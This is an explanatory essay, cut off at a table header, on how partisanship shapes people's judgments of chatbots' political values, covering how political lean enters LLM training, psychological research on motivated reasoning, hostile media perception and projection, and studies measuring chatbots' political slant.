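# How Party and Ideology Shape Judgments of AI Values

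## What does it mean to project politics onto an AI system?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text how to produce text. People disagree about which political values these systems should follow and which they already have. Partisan projection means letting one's own party or ideology shape which political values one sees in an AI system or expects it to have. Research on it draws on older psychological work about how partisans read the news and weigh evidence, and most of the data come from the United States.

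Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether tax money should help parents pay for private or religious schools. The chatbot replies with a short paragraph in favour, one of equal length against, and a closing line about trade-offs. A voucher supporter decides that the chatbot leans left, since half the answer defends keeping the money in public schools. An opponent reads the same answer and decides that it leans right, because it treats vouchers as a respectable policy at all. They can't both be right about the lean, though they could both be wrong. The readers are imaginary, but the question and the answer format are real. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the voucher question and 199 other prompts on contested American issues to LLMs, and had 7,434 people in the US rate the answers.

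### How values get into a model

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, divide LLM training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model generates documents, with whatever biases the training documents had. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

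Developers choose a model's pre-training text even if they don't choose a political position for it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other LLMs to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pre-training documents were classified as neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pre- and post-training dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The widest gap was in a set of example answers for post-training, not in the raw web text. The stances in the data also correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88 across eight policy issues), and for most models this already held before post-training. A correlation over so few issues can't establish what caused what, and the method only works where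 developers publish their data.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the LLM is trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The people comparing answers have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students. Some developers replace part of the human comparison with a written list of principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that these steps, which are taken to be engineering, involve political choices about who writes the examples, whose preferences count and which principles make the list.

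A model's politics may depend more on the example answers used in fine-tuning than on human ratings. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), fine-tuning sets a model's values, and later preference training with widely used datasets mostly reinforces them, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express much the same values. When the researchers built datasets with a wider gap in values between preferred and rejected answers, preference training did change the model's values.

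The mix of opinions in the examples doesn't pass straight through, either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which the majority of Republicans and the majority of Democrats give different answers. They post-trained three small models on mixes that ran from all Republican to all Democratic in steps of ten percentage points, and then computed an agreement score:

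Agreement = D / (D + R)

Here D is the number of questions on which the model gave the Democratic majority's answer, and R the number on which it gave the Republican majority's. A model that reproduced a 70% Democratic training mix would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, the models scored farther from 0.5 than the mix did, but having them reason before answering brought their scores back close to it. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples could remove an existing lean, but direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed the lean when the new data were balanced. A developer can therefore use balanced data and still end up with a slanted model, so the lean of an output is poor evidence of what the developer wanted.

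The last way politics can enter an AI system is through the text that a company or user adds at the time of use. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of a Washington Post test. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the test's 30-word limit, and to 34% without any of its added instructions.

### What a model is supposed to follow

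An alignment target is the set of values, rules or decision procedure that developers try to make an AI system follow. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between targets based on what a person intends, what the person desires and what is of value. These differ when someone reasons badly or asks for help with something harmful. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives examples of statements that people might offer as values for an AI: it should rectify historical injustices, it should state only proven facts, it should be fun. The paper sets three conditions for including values in a target. People must be able to understand them, and they must be clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by. There must also be some way to combine or reconcile them, which is the condition that political disagreement affects most.

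Some alignment targets consist of particular values. Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, proposes five foundational values and derives a research agenda from them. Other targets specify a procedure for choosing the values, such as holding a vote, convening a deliberative assembly, or following the wishes of whoever is using the system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a "fair process" view on which a system may count as aligned if its objectives were set in an inclusive, transparent and fair way, even though people still disagree about them.

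Following each user's own wishes is also a procedure, and it doesn't require users to agree with each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that keep a running estimate of their user's values and update it a little at each step. If the estimate lags and the assistant has a lot of influence, the assistant pulls the user back toward values they were leaving behind.

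People can favour a procedure because of the outcome they expect from it, even if a procedure sounds less partisan than a list of values and perhaps is. A voucher opponent who assumes that most of the country agrees with her has a reason to want a vote, because she expects it to go against vouchers. Neuman raises the opposite worry, that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy and could then accuse a model that resisted it of failing to represent human values. Testing whether people support a procedure for its fairness therefore requires asking what outcome they expect and whether they would still support it if they lost.

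### Three things that look alike

People may assume that an AI shares their values, as they also do with other people, which is called social projection. They may see a balanced answer as biased against their side, which media researchers call the hostile media effect. Or they may see the AI's lean correctly and approve or disapprove of it. Only the first two are errors of perception. A Republican who dislikes a left lean that the AI really has is objecting to its values.

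One error makes the machine seem closer than it is and the other makes it seem farther away, so a survey that averages over them could find no effect even when both are present.

To catch social projection, one asks people to predict what the AI will do and compares the predictions with their own choices. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, did this with 300 people in the US. The subjects first made choices about risk, delayed payment, giving money away and simple games. Then they predicted the average choice of a chatbot acting for a human user, with a bonus for landing within 10% of the right number. The researchers describe a prediction this way:

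Prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's bias

The AI's bias is the gap between its choice and the average human choice. Someone who understood the AI perfectly would not let their own choices affect their predictions (ρ = 0) and would account for the AI's bias in full (r = 1). The subjects' predictions tracked their own choices, although everyone was predicting the same chatbot, and experience with AI made no clear difference. In a follow-up with 300 new subjects, people projected onto other humans about as much as onto AI. The study shows that people project onto AI, but none of the problems was political, so it does not show that partisans project their politics. In a political version, Republicans and Democrats would predict a chatbot's answer on vouchers before reading it. Everyone would need to predict the same fixed chatbot, because a user whose assistant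 has adapted to them over months of conversation may be right to expect agreement.

Testing for the hostile media effect, in which people on opposing sides each see the same text as biased against them, requires a different study design. Both sides must rate the text, because complaints from one side may only mean that it favors the other. Researchers also need a reason to call the text balanced that doesn't depend on readers' ratings. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on biased news, warns that such ratings may reflect the rater's affiliation more than the article. Stray and colleagues balanced their text by giving each side a paragraph of the same length and varying which came first.

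People may also have heard that an AI system is biased before they read any of its answers. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans read a warning that models like ChatGPT learn from left-leaning material and may lean left, while Democrats read that such models learn from right-leaning material and may lean right. Participants who report bias after that may be repeating the warning.

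Researchers can check whether people perceive a chatbot's lean correctly only if they know the lean in advance, and the easiest way to know it is to assign it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested fact-checking bots that had been given a left or right slant, and most participants could tell which was which. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the instructions named the chatbot's party, yet 26.6% of participants did not perceive its stance as the researchers intended. Nobody has assigned a lean to the chatbots that companies release, so researchers have to rely on agreement between political opponents, which is weaker evidence. For example, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in nearly all models' answers to 18 of 30 questions.

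It is easy to mistake a complaint about a balanced answer for the hostile media effect. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant read a balanced answer about school vouchers and wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." The participant went on to deny that the question had two sides. This reader recognized that the answer gave both sides and objected to it for that reason.

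### Party, ideology and facts

A judgment of an AI could follow party, which is loyalty to a group, or ideology, which is a set of positions or the label people give to their own. In Stray and colleagues' data, each participant stated a position on four issues, and a majority mixed liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty lined up poorly with the main left-right axis. Party and ideology also seem to matter separately in Germany. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) includes a regression on 1,800 German respondents in which political orientation and a preference for the Greens each predicted how much importance people gave to accuracy in AI. The links were weak, and the whole model, which also included education, age and AI use, explained less than 8% of the variation.

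Whether people judge a chatbot by party or by ideology matters because party judgments can change quickly. An elite cue (a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about which side something is on) could change the opinion of people who judge by party even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same, while people who judge by ideology should change their opinion only if the answers change. An experimenter can separate the two by putting a Democratic label on conservative content or a Republican label on liberal content.

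Stray and colleagues distinguish questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", from questions of fact, such as "is climate change occurring?", and study only the first kind. On factual questions, Neuman observes that a model may seem biased because it rejects a falsehood. He also describes the reverse case, in which a model adopts a contested ideology and presents it as neutral reason. Value questions have no correct answer to check a model against, so a charge of bias presupposes some other baseline, such as equal space for each side or the average opinion of the public. Two people who choose different baselines can both perceive an answer accurately and still disagree about whether it is biased.

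The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes over facts are really about which sources to believe and how to read them. Even so, a study that mixes the two kinds can't distinguish party loyalty from a desire for correct answers.

### Why "mainly" needs a comparison

The central question is whether people judge an AI system, or a proposed target for its training, mainly by whether it seems to share their politics. Politics plausibly has some influence, but to be the main influence, political agreement must affect people's judgments more than accuracy, fairness or safety do.

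People do name those other grounds. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI in their own words. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, protection from harm in 21%, and equality or social justice in 12%. In 18%, people objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a smaller study in which people chose between two sets of written principles for AI. Factuality was the most common theme in their reasons. Fairness came up 7 times when they explained which set they personally preferred, and 13 times when they explained which should govern AI.

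People's stated reasons can be ambiguous, though. Some of those who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, and others wanted an end to "political correctness", so the same word can cover opposite political demands. Ratings can be ambiguous too. Stray and colleagues asked readers whether an answer was fair, whether it was biased against their view, whether they approved of it and whether they could trust the AI, and found that all of these ratings rose and fell together. A reader who calls an answer unfair may be judging its fairness or objecting to the side it took.

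The useful cases are those in which a reader's grounds for judging an answer conflict, such as when a false answer helps the reader's party and a true one hurts it. Value questions don't allow that test, so the contrast has to come from fairness or safety, and both are hard to vary without also changing the politics of the answer.

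## What does research on motivated reasoning show, and what is disputed?

Psychologists were arguing over how to interpret judgments like these long before chatbots existed. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, such as one that favours one's party. It would explain why a partisan calls a balanced answer biased. Another possible explanation is that the partisan started with different beliefs, which make the answer look wrong.

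### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), from the wish to reach a particular answer (a directional goal). Both affect which memories and rules of thumb people use. Experimenters created accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more, for example by telling people that they would have to justify their judgments to others. People then relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this instruction worked only if people heard it before they saw the evidence, not if they heard it afterwards, just before judging.

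Directional goals don't let people believe whatever they want. On Kunda's account, people search their memories for material that supports the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided. They adopt the conclusion only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment, researchers led some introverts and extraverts to believe that extraversion is an advantage, and led others to believe the same of introversion. Introverts and extraverts both rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts rated themselves well above the introverts in both conditions.

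If Kunda is right, a Republican who wants to believe that a chatbot leans left still needs some evidence for it. A chatbot that answers millions of questions will probably provide an example, as well as one for a Democrat who wants to believe it leans right.

### Sceptical readers of political arguments

Many of the studies that Kunda reviews are about how people see themselves or someone they expect to date. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tested the idea in politics, through two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either affirmative action or gun control. The arguments came from political parties and from groups such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers edited them to similar length and difficulty. They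 repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside. Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge still rated their own side's arguments as stronger, while those with weak views or little knowledge mostly didn't.

A computer timed the students' reading without their knowledge. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). The difference was clearly larger among knowledgeable students and among committed ones. In the second experiment, the students also listed their thoughts. They listed more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these were critical.

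In another task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened about six from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes before and after each task, and found that the views of the most knowledgeable third became more extreme. Their attitudes on affirmative action were about 27% more extreme after they rated a balanced set of arguments.

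That last result, attitude polarization, is the most striking but also the least secure. The evidence comes from groups of about 40 students, in which most of the partisans were Democrats, and earlier experiments that compared attitudes before and after had mostly failed to find it. Taber and Lodge were also unsure whether to call any of this irrational. Someone who has thought hard about gun control may have good reason to trust that thinking over an interest group's pamphlet. On that view, they write, "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article.

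### Protecting one's place in a group

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, proposed a more specific motive, which he calls identity protection. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' respect if she holds an opinion they reject. This gives her a reason to interpret the evidence as they do. In the Cultural Cognition Project's 2015 blog post *Key Insight*, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, since "only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics". People do have ties to others who share their values, and researchers use political outlook as a rough indicator of those ties. A person's judgment of an AI might therefore seem to follow ideology when it actually follows what their friends think of the AI.

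Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) tested the idea with arithmetic in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Comparing only 223 with 107 makes the cream look effective, but 75% of its users improved, against 84% of the others. People who were good with numbers usually spotted this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on concealed handguns. Here numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the reader's politics, so left and right disagreed most among people who were good with numbers.

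Later studies have not supported the claim that people who reason better are more partisan in their reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they had seen new evidence with the beliefs predicted by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to those predictions. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Neither result directly contradicts Taber and Lodge, whose study measured how much students knew about politics, not how well they reasoned.

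### Two complaints about one broadcast

Partisans readily accept congenial arguments, but they often complain that news coverage is biased against their side. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair, pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the networks favoured the other.

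The students disagreed partly because they had different standards for fairness. Someone who believes that nearly all the good evidence favours one side will find an even split unfair, even without wishful thinking. But the students also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16%. The two sides still disagreed about bias when the researchers controlled for what each student thought the programmes contained, so differences in both standards and perception seem to have contributed. Students on each side also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against their own side, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

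The study doesn't establish that the coverage was balanced. Neutral students gave it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli rating, although the better-informed among them rated it about midway between the two camps. The effect also doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Of those who did see bias, 89% thought it ran against their own candidate. In pilot studies after the election, Carter and Reagan supporters who rated particular articles showed no general tendency to see them as hostile, though few of them felt strongly about either candidate by then.

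Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski (2025) report in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* that researchers have since found the effect in many countries and on topics from abortion to global warming, and that a meta-analysis found it to be small to moderate. In one experiment they review, partisans saw an article on genetically modified food as hostile when they thought a journalist had written it, but the effect disappeared when they thought a student had.

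Huh and colleagues tested whether people see less hostile bias in news when they think an AI wrote it. In two experiments with 1,197 Americans in all, everyone read the same balanced article on gun regulation, supposedly from *USA Today*. Readers who believed that an AI had written it saw less hostile bias than readers who believed that a journalist had. This difference appeared only among people with negative or moderate views of AI, although the researchers had expected it to be largest among those with positive views. So partisans don't automatically treat a machine as an opponent, at least when it writes for a familiar newspaper. They might see more hostile bias in a chatbot that politicians have accused of bias.

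### Assuming that others agree

When people have to guess at opinions they can't observe, they tend to err by assuming that others share their own, which is called social projection. The best-known form is the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice estimate that it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused guessed about a third.

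These guesses are less foolish than they look. Suppose that a student has no idea how many others would wear the board, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. Her own choice is then her only piece of data. Bayes' rule gives the expected share of people who would choose as she did:

Expected share = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that projection is a mistake only when people give their own choice more weight than anyone else's. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people do this. Participants kept using their own answers as a guide even after seeing that twenty randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

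Voters also seem to project their views onto politicians. In *Dove-Hawk Placements in the 1968 Election* (1974), Granberg and Brent found that Americans placed the presidential candidate they preferred close to their own position on the Vietnam War. This is limited evidence of projection, because a voter may instead prefer a candidate who already agrees with her, or adopt the view of a candidate she likes. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), Little and Nunnari asked people what share of a ballot measure's endorsers were Democrats. Democrats who liked the measure gave a figure about 20% higher than Democrats who disliked it. Republicans showed no such difference, perhaps because the question asked only about Democrats.

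The closest older parallel to guessing an AI's values may be guessing God's. Epley and colleagues (2009), in *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs*, asked mostly Christian Americans about issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Participants' views matched the views they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people, including the average American. This could be because believers take their views from their religion, so the researchers also changed participants' views, for example by having some write and deliver a speech on the death penalty. When participants' opinions shifted, their estimates of God's opinion shifted too, while their estimates of other people's opinions moved much less.

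Believers could show this pattern without wanting God to agree with them. Anyone who thinks capital punishment is wrong and that God knows right from wrong has to conclude that God opposes it. The same reasoning applies to an AI that someone considers well informed and to a procedure that someone considers fair, which is one reason people expect fair procedures to arrive at their own view. This inference gets weaker once people learn how the system actually answers, and anyone can learn that by asking a chatbot, a check they don't have with God.

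### The prior-belief objection

Most research on motivated reasoning faces an old objection. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies this objection to modern political experiments. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) adds that people who want only to be accurate may still disagree about which sources are credible, and will then respond differently to the same report.

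A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a source is either reliable, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or unreliable, in which case it is right 50% of the time. Beforehand, the two are equally likely. The source then denies some claim. Because the starting chances are equal, Bayes' rule reduces to this:

P(reliable, given the denial) = P(denial if reliable) / [P(denial if reliable) + P(denial if unreliable)]

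A reader who was 90% sure that the claim was true would expect a reliable source, one that is right 90% of the time, to deny it with probability 0.18. This combines the chance of a mistaken denial if the claim is true (0.9 × 0.1) with the chance of a correct denial if it is false (0.1 × 0.9). An unreliable source would deny the claim half the time. If she initially thought the source was as likely to be reliable as not, a denial would lower her estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%.

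A second reader gave the claim only a 10% chance of being true. He would expect a reliable source to deny it with probability (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82, so his new estimate that the source is reliable is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. Both readers started with an estimate of 50%, saw the same denial and applied the same rule, and neither had a preferred conclusion. If the source were a chatbot and the readers a Republican and a Democrat, a survey would show a large partisan gap in trust.

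The calculation goes further. Suppose that another source, with the same odds of being reliable, now affirms the claim. The reader who began at 90% will rate the source that agrees with her at about 60% and the one that disagrees at about 21%. This is the same pattern as in Taber and Lodge's argument ratings. But her belief in the claim, which the denial had lowered to about 79%, goes back to exactly 90%. Balanced evidence leaves her where she started, so this simple model can explain lopsided ratings but not attitude polarization. (Bayesian models with more moving parts can produce polarization too.)

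Large experiments fit the simple model fairly well on this point. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three big survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no backlash, and people who received unwelcome information tended to move toward it, as both readers in the example do. This may depend on tone. In New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, a researcher describes experiments that tailored counterarguments to each participant's own reasons for an important belief. Bland counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made them hold their original position more strongly.

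### Which designs can tell motive from prior belief?

Tappin and colleagues criticise two standard designs. In outcome switching, participants read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. In party-cue experiments, the same policy or message comes with an endorsement from one party or the other. Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of motive in these designs, because the treatment changes other things too. A surprising conclusion is a reason to suspect the methods, and a party's endorsement gives people information about the policy. The experiment in which people were warned about ChatGPT's political bias has the same problem, since the warning also gave them a reason to trust ChatGPT less.

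*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives favoured information that suited their politics to nearly the same degree. This is good evidence against the idea that only one side is biased, but pooling the experiments doesn't separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs.

Researchers can get around this problem by giving people a message that, given their own beliefs, is no evidence of whether its source is truthful. They ask for a number, such as a crime rate, and have each participant name the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall below. A source that may or may not be truthful then reports that the truth is higher. Since "higher" and "lower" seemed equally likely to this participant, a truthful source and an untruthful one were each 50% likely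 to give that report, so the participant's trust in the source should not change. According to Little and Nunnari, participants in an experiment of this kind nevertheless trusted messages more when they reported the direction the participants wanted. This is about the best evidence there is that politically motivated reasoning is real. But the test is unrealistic, because political news rarely arrives in such a form.

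Before the 2016 US presidential election, some people wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. An experiment gave participants new evidence about the likely winner. They revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected.

Little and Nunnari's own test uses the order in which people learn things. If one writes beliefs as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false), and two pieces of information are independent, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

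Final belief = prior belief + weight of the endorsement + weight of the argument

A party endorsement should influence a motivated reader more when it comes before the arguments, because she can dismiss an argument against her party's position only if she knows that position when she reads the argument. The order would make no difference to a reader who simply added up the endorsement and the arguments.

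In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans in the US judged six real state ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure. Their own party's endorsement moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. They rated arguments that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the endorsement had no more influence when people saw it before the argument than when they saw it afterwards, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect of order. In a conventional study without this comparison, researchers would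 probably have reported the other results as motivated reasoning.

The second experiment dropped the party labels and told people to argue for or against a measure. People who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue prompts more motivated reasoning than partisanship alone. They also suggest, more speculatively, that activists and politicians may be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

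The order test can't detect a motive that shaped someone's beliefs years before the experiment. It also gives everyone the same material, whereas Taber and Lodge's students, when they could choose, sought out their own side's arguments. Still, the contrast between the two experiments matters for research on AI. Someone who quietly rates a chatbot's answer for a survey is in much the same position as the participants in the first experiment, while someone who is arguing with the chatbot, or posting a screenshot to prove that it is biased, is closer to those in the second.

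In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. If people judge AI the same way, party labels should most influence those who have never seen what a system does, and telling them to think harder won't weaken that influence much.

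An order test for chatbots would be easy to run. Half the participants would learn a model's supposed political lean before reading its answer and half afterwards, and everyone would then rate the answer. If the label had a larger effect when it came first, that would suggest it had changed how people read the answer. The distinction matters for anyone trying to build trust in an AI system across party lines. The reader who gave the source a 26% chance of being reliable would raise that figure if the source proved right about things she could check, but a reader with a motive may find reasons to discount the checks as well.

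## How much political slant do chatbots have?

Showing that a reader projects politics onto a chatbot requires evidence about the chatbot's answers that doesn't depend on that reader's opinion of them. Researchers therefore look for measured slant, the political lean of a model's output as scored by a test, a human coder or another model. They measure it in several ways, which agree on some findings but not others. Nearly all the results concern American politics.

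### Four measures of the same chatbots

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied four methods to 20 chatbots from 2024. For comparison, he also included base models, which have had only pre-training, and two models called Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, each fine-tuned on data from one side of politics.

One method compares a chatbot's language with that of politicians. From speeches in Congress, Rozado drew up two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other. Democrats favour "gun violence" and "minimum wage", Republicans "southern border" and "tax increases". The chatbots then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado compared how often the phrases turned up:

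Slant = JSD(chatbot, Democrats) − JSD(chatbot, Republicans)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are, and is 0 when they are identical. A negative slant means that a chatbot writes more like a Democrat, and all 20 chatbots had a negative slant. As a check, Rozado applied the phrase lists to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated well (r = 0.80) with ratings by AllSides, an organisation that classifies news media as left or right.

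Using a party's phrases doesn't mean sharing its positions, though, since an argument against a minimum wage has to mention the minimum wage. A score of zero may also not mean neutral. Rightwing GPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, although its training was meant to put it far to the right. Rozado suspects that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a chatbot with no politics would score as mildly Democratic.

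For the second measure, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It labelled most of each chatbot's recommendations left-leaning. These labels depend on what gpt-4o-mini counts as centrist, and GPT-4o, a larger model in the same family, was among the more slanted chatbots in the study.

The same model also scored how positively the chatbots wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and found that they wrote more positively about those on the left. This difference may not be entirely due to political slant, because public figures differ in more than their politics. For example, an accurate sentence about a politician's criminal conviction will score as negative regardless of the writer's views.

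Finally, Rozado gave the models three political quizzes, ten times each. On average, the chatbots scored left of centre on both economic and social questions. Base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but mildly left on the other measures. Rozado attributes this difference to base models often answering quizzes incoherently, since random answers, like moderate ones, can produce a centrist score.

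To rank the chatbots, Rozado put all four measures on a common scale and averaged them:

z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least slanted, followed by Grok Beta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth, GPT-4o seventeenth, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. The ranking looks fragile, because a larger version of Gemma 1.1 came sixteenth, and Rozado warns that the models might rank differently under another mix of methods. The formula subtracts the average score, so a combined score of zero means a model is typical of the group. Evidence that the whole group leans left must therefore come from the separate measures.

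### Quizzes and their wording

Quizzes are easy to run, and critics have attacked them more than any other method. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports how seven chatbots answered two of them. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements on economic and social matters, and the Pew Research Center's typology quiz has 16 questions. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats and used the most frequent answer. If a chatbot declined, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Most chose an option after a reminder or two. Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly refused or called its choice arbitrary.

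The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, except for Grok. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, yet it came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes. Arya, from the right-wing network Gab, was the most conservative of the seven, but that result is based on its most frequent answers, which hide the fact that its responses varied on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them.

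In Pew's quiz, respondents also rate each party from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, while Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. So a chatbot can take liberal positions on issues without rating the Democratic Party higher, and users who judge slant by issue positions will reach a different verdict from users who judge it by party ratings.

The usual objection to quizzes is that a chatbot's answers change with the wording. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, reviews research in which a model's apparent politics varied with the topic or phrasing, and considers many of the multiple-choice studies unreliable. The problem extends beyond quizzes. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the chatbots in that study were "sensitive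 to steering". OpenAI's objection is that people rarely ask chatbots anything like a quiz question.

Sensitivity to wording is a good reason to distrust a model's exact position on a political map. It's a weaker reason to distrust the direction of the lean, since random effects should push about as many models right as left. Systematic effects could still mislead. For example, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look left-wing on a quiz made up mostly of left-wing statements. But Hagendorff cites one study that controlled for sensitivity to wording and still found a left lean.

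Researchers outside the United States have tested chatbots with questionnaires written for voters. In early 2026, a Danish team asked models from several companies to take positions on statements from Denmark's 2022 and 2026 candidate tests (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). According to Hagendorff, earlier studies of this type found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian lean.

### Political answers in thirty words

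Open-ended questions come closer to what people actually type. For the Washington Post's test of June 2026, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, used questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble those of ordinary users. A reporter sorted each answer by hand according to whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The newspaper also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort those answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* give figures for each model:

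| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
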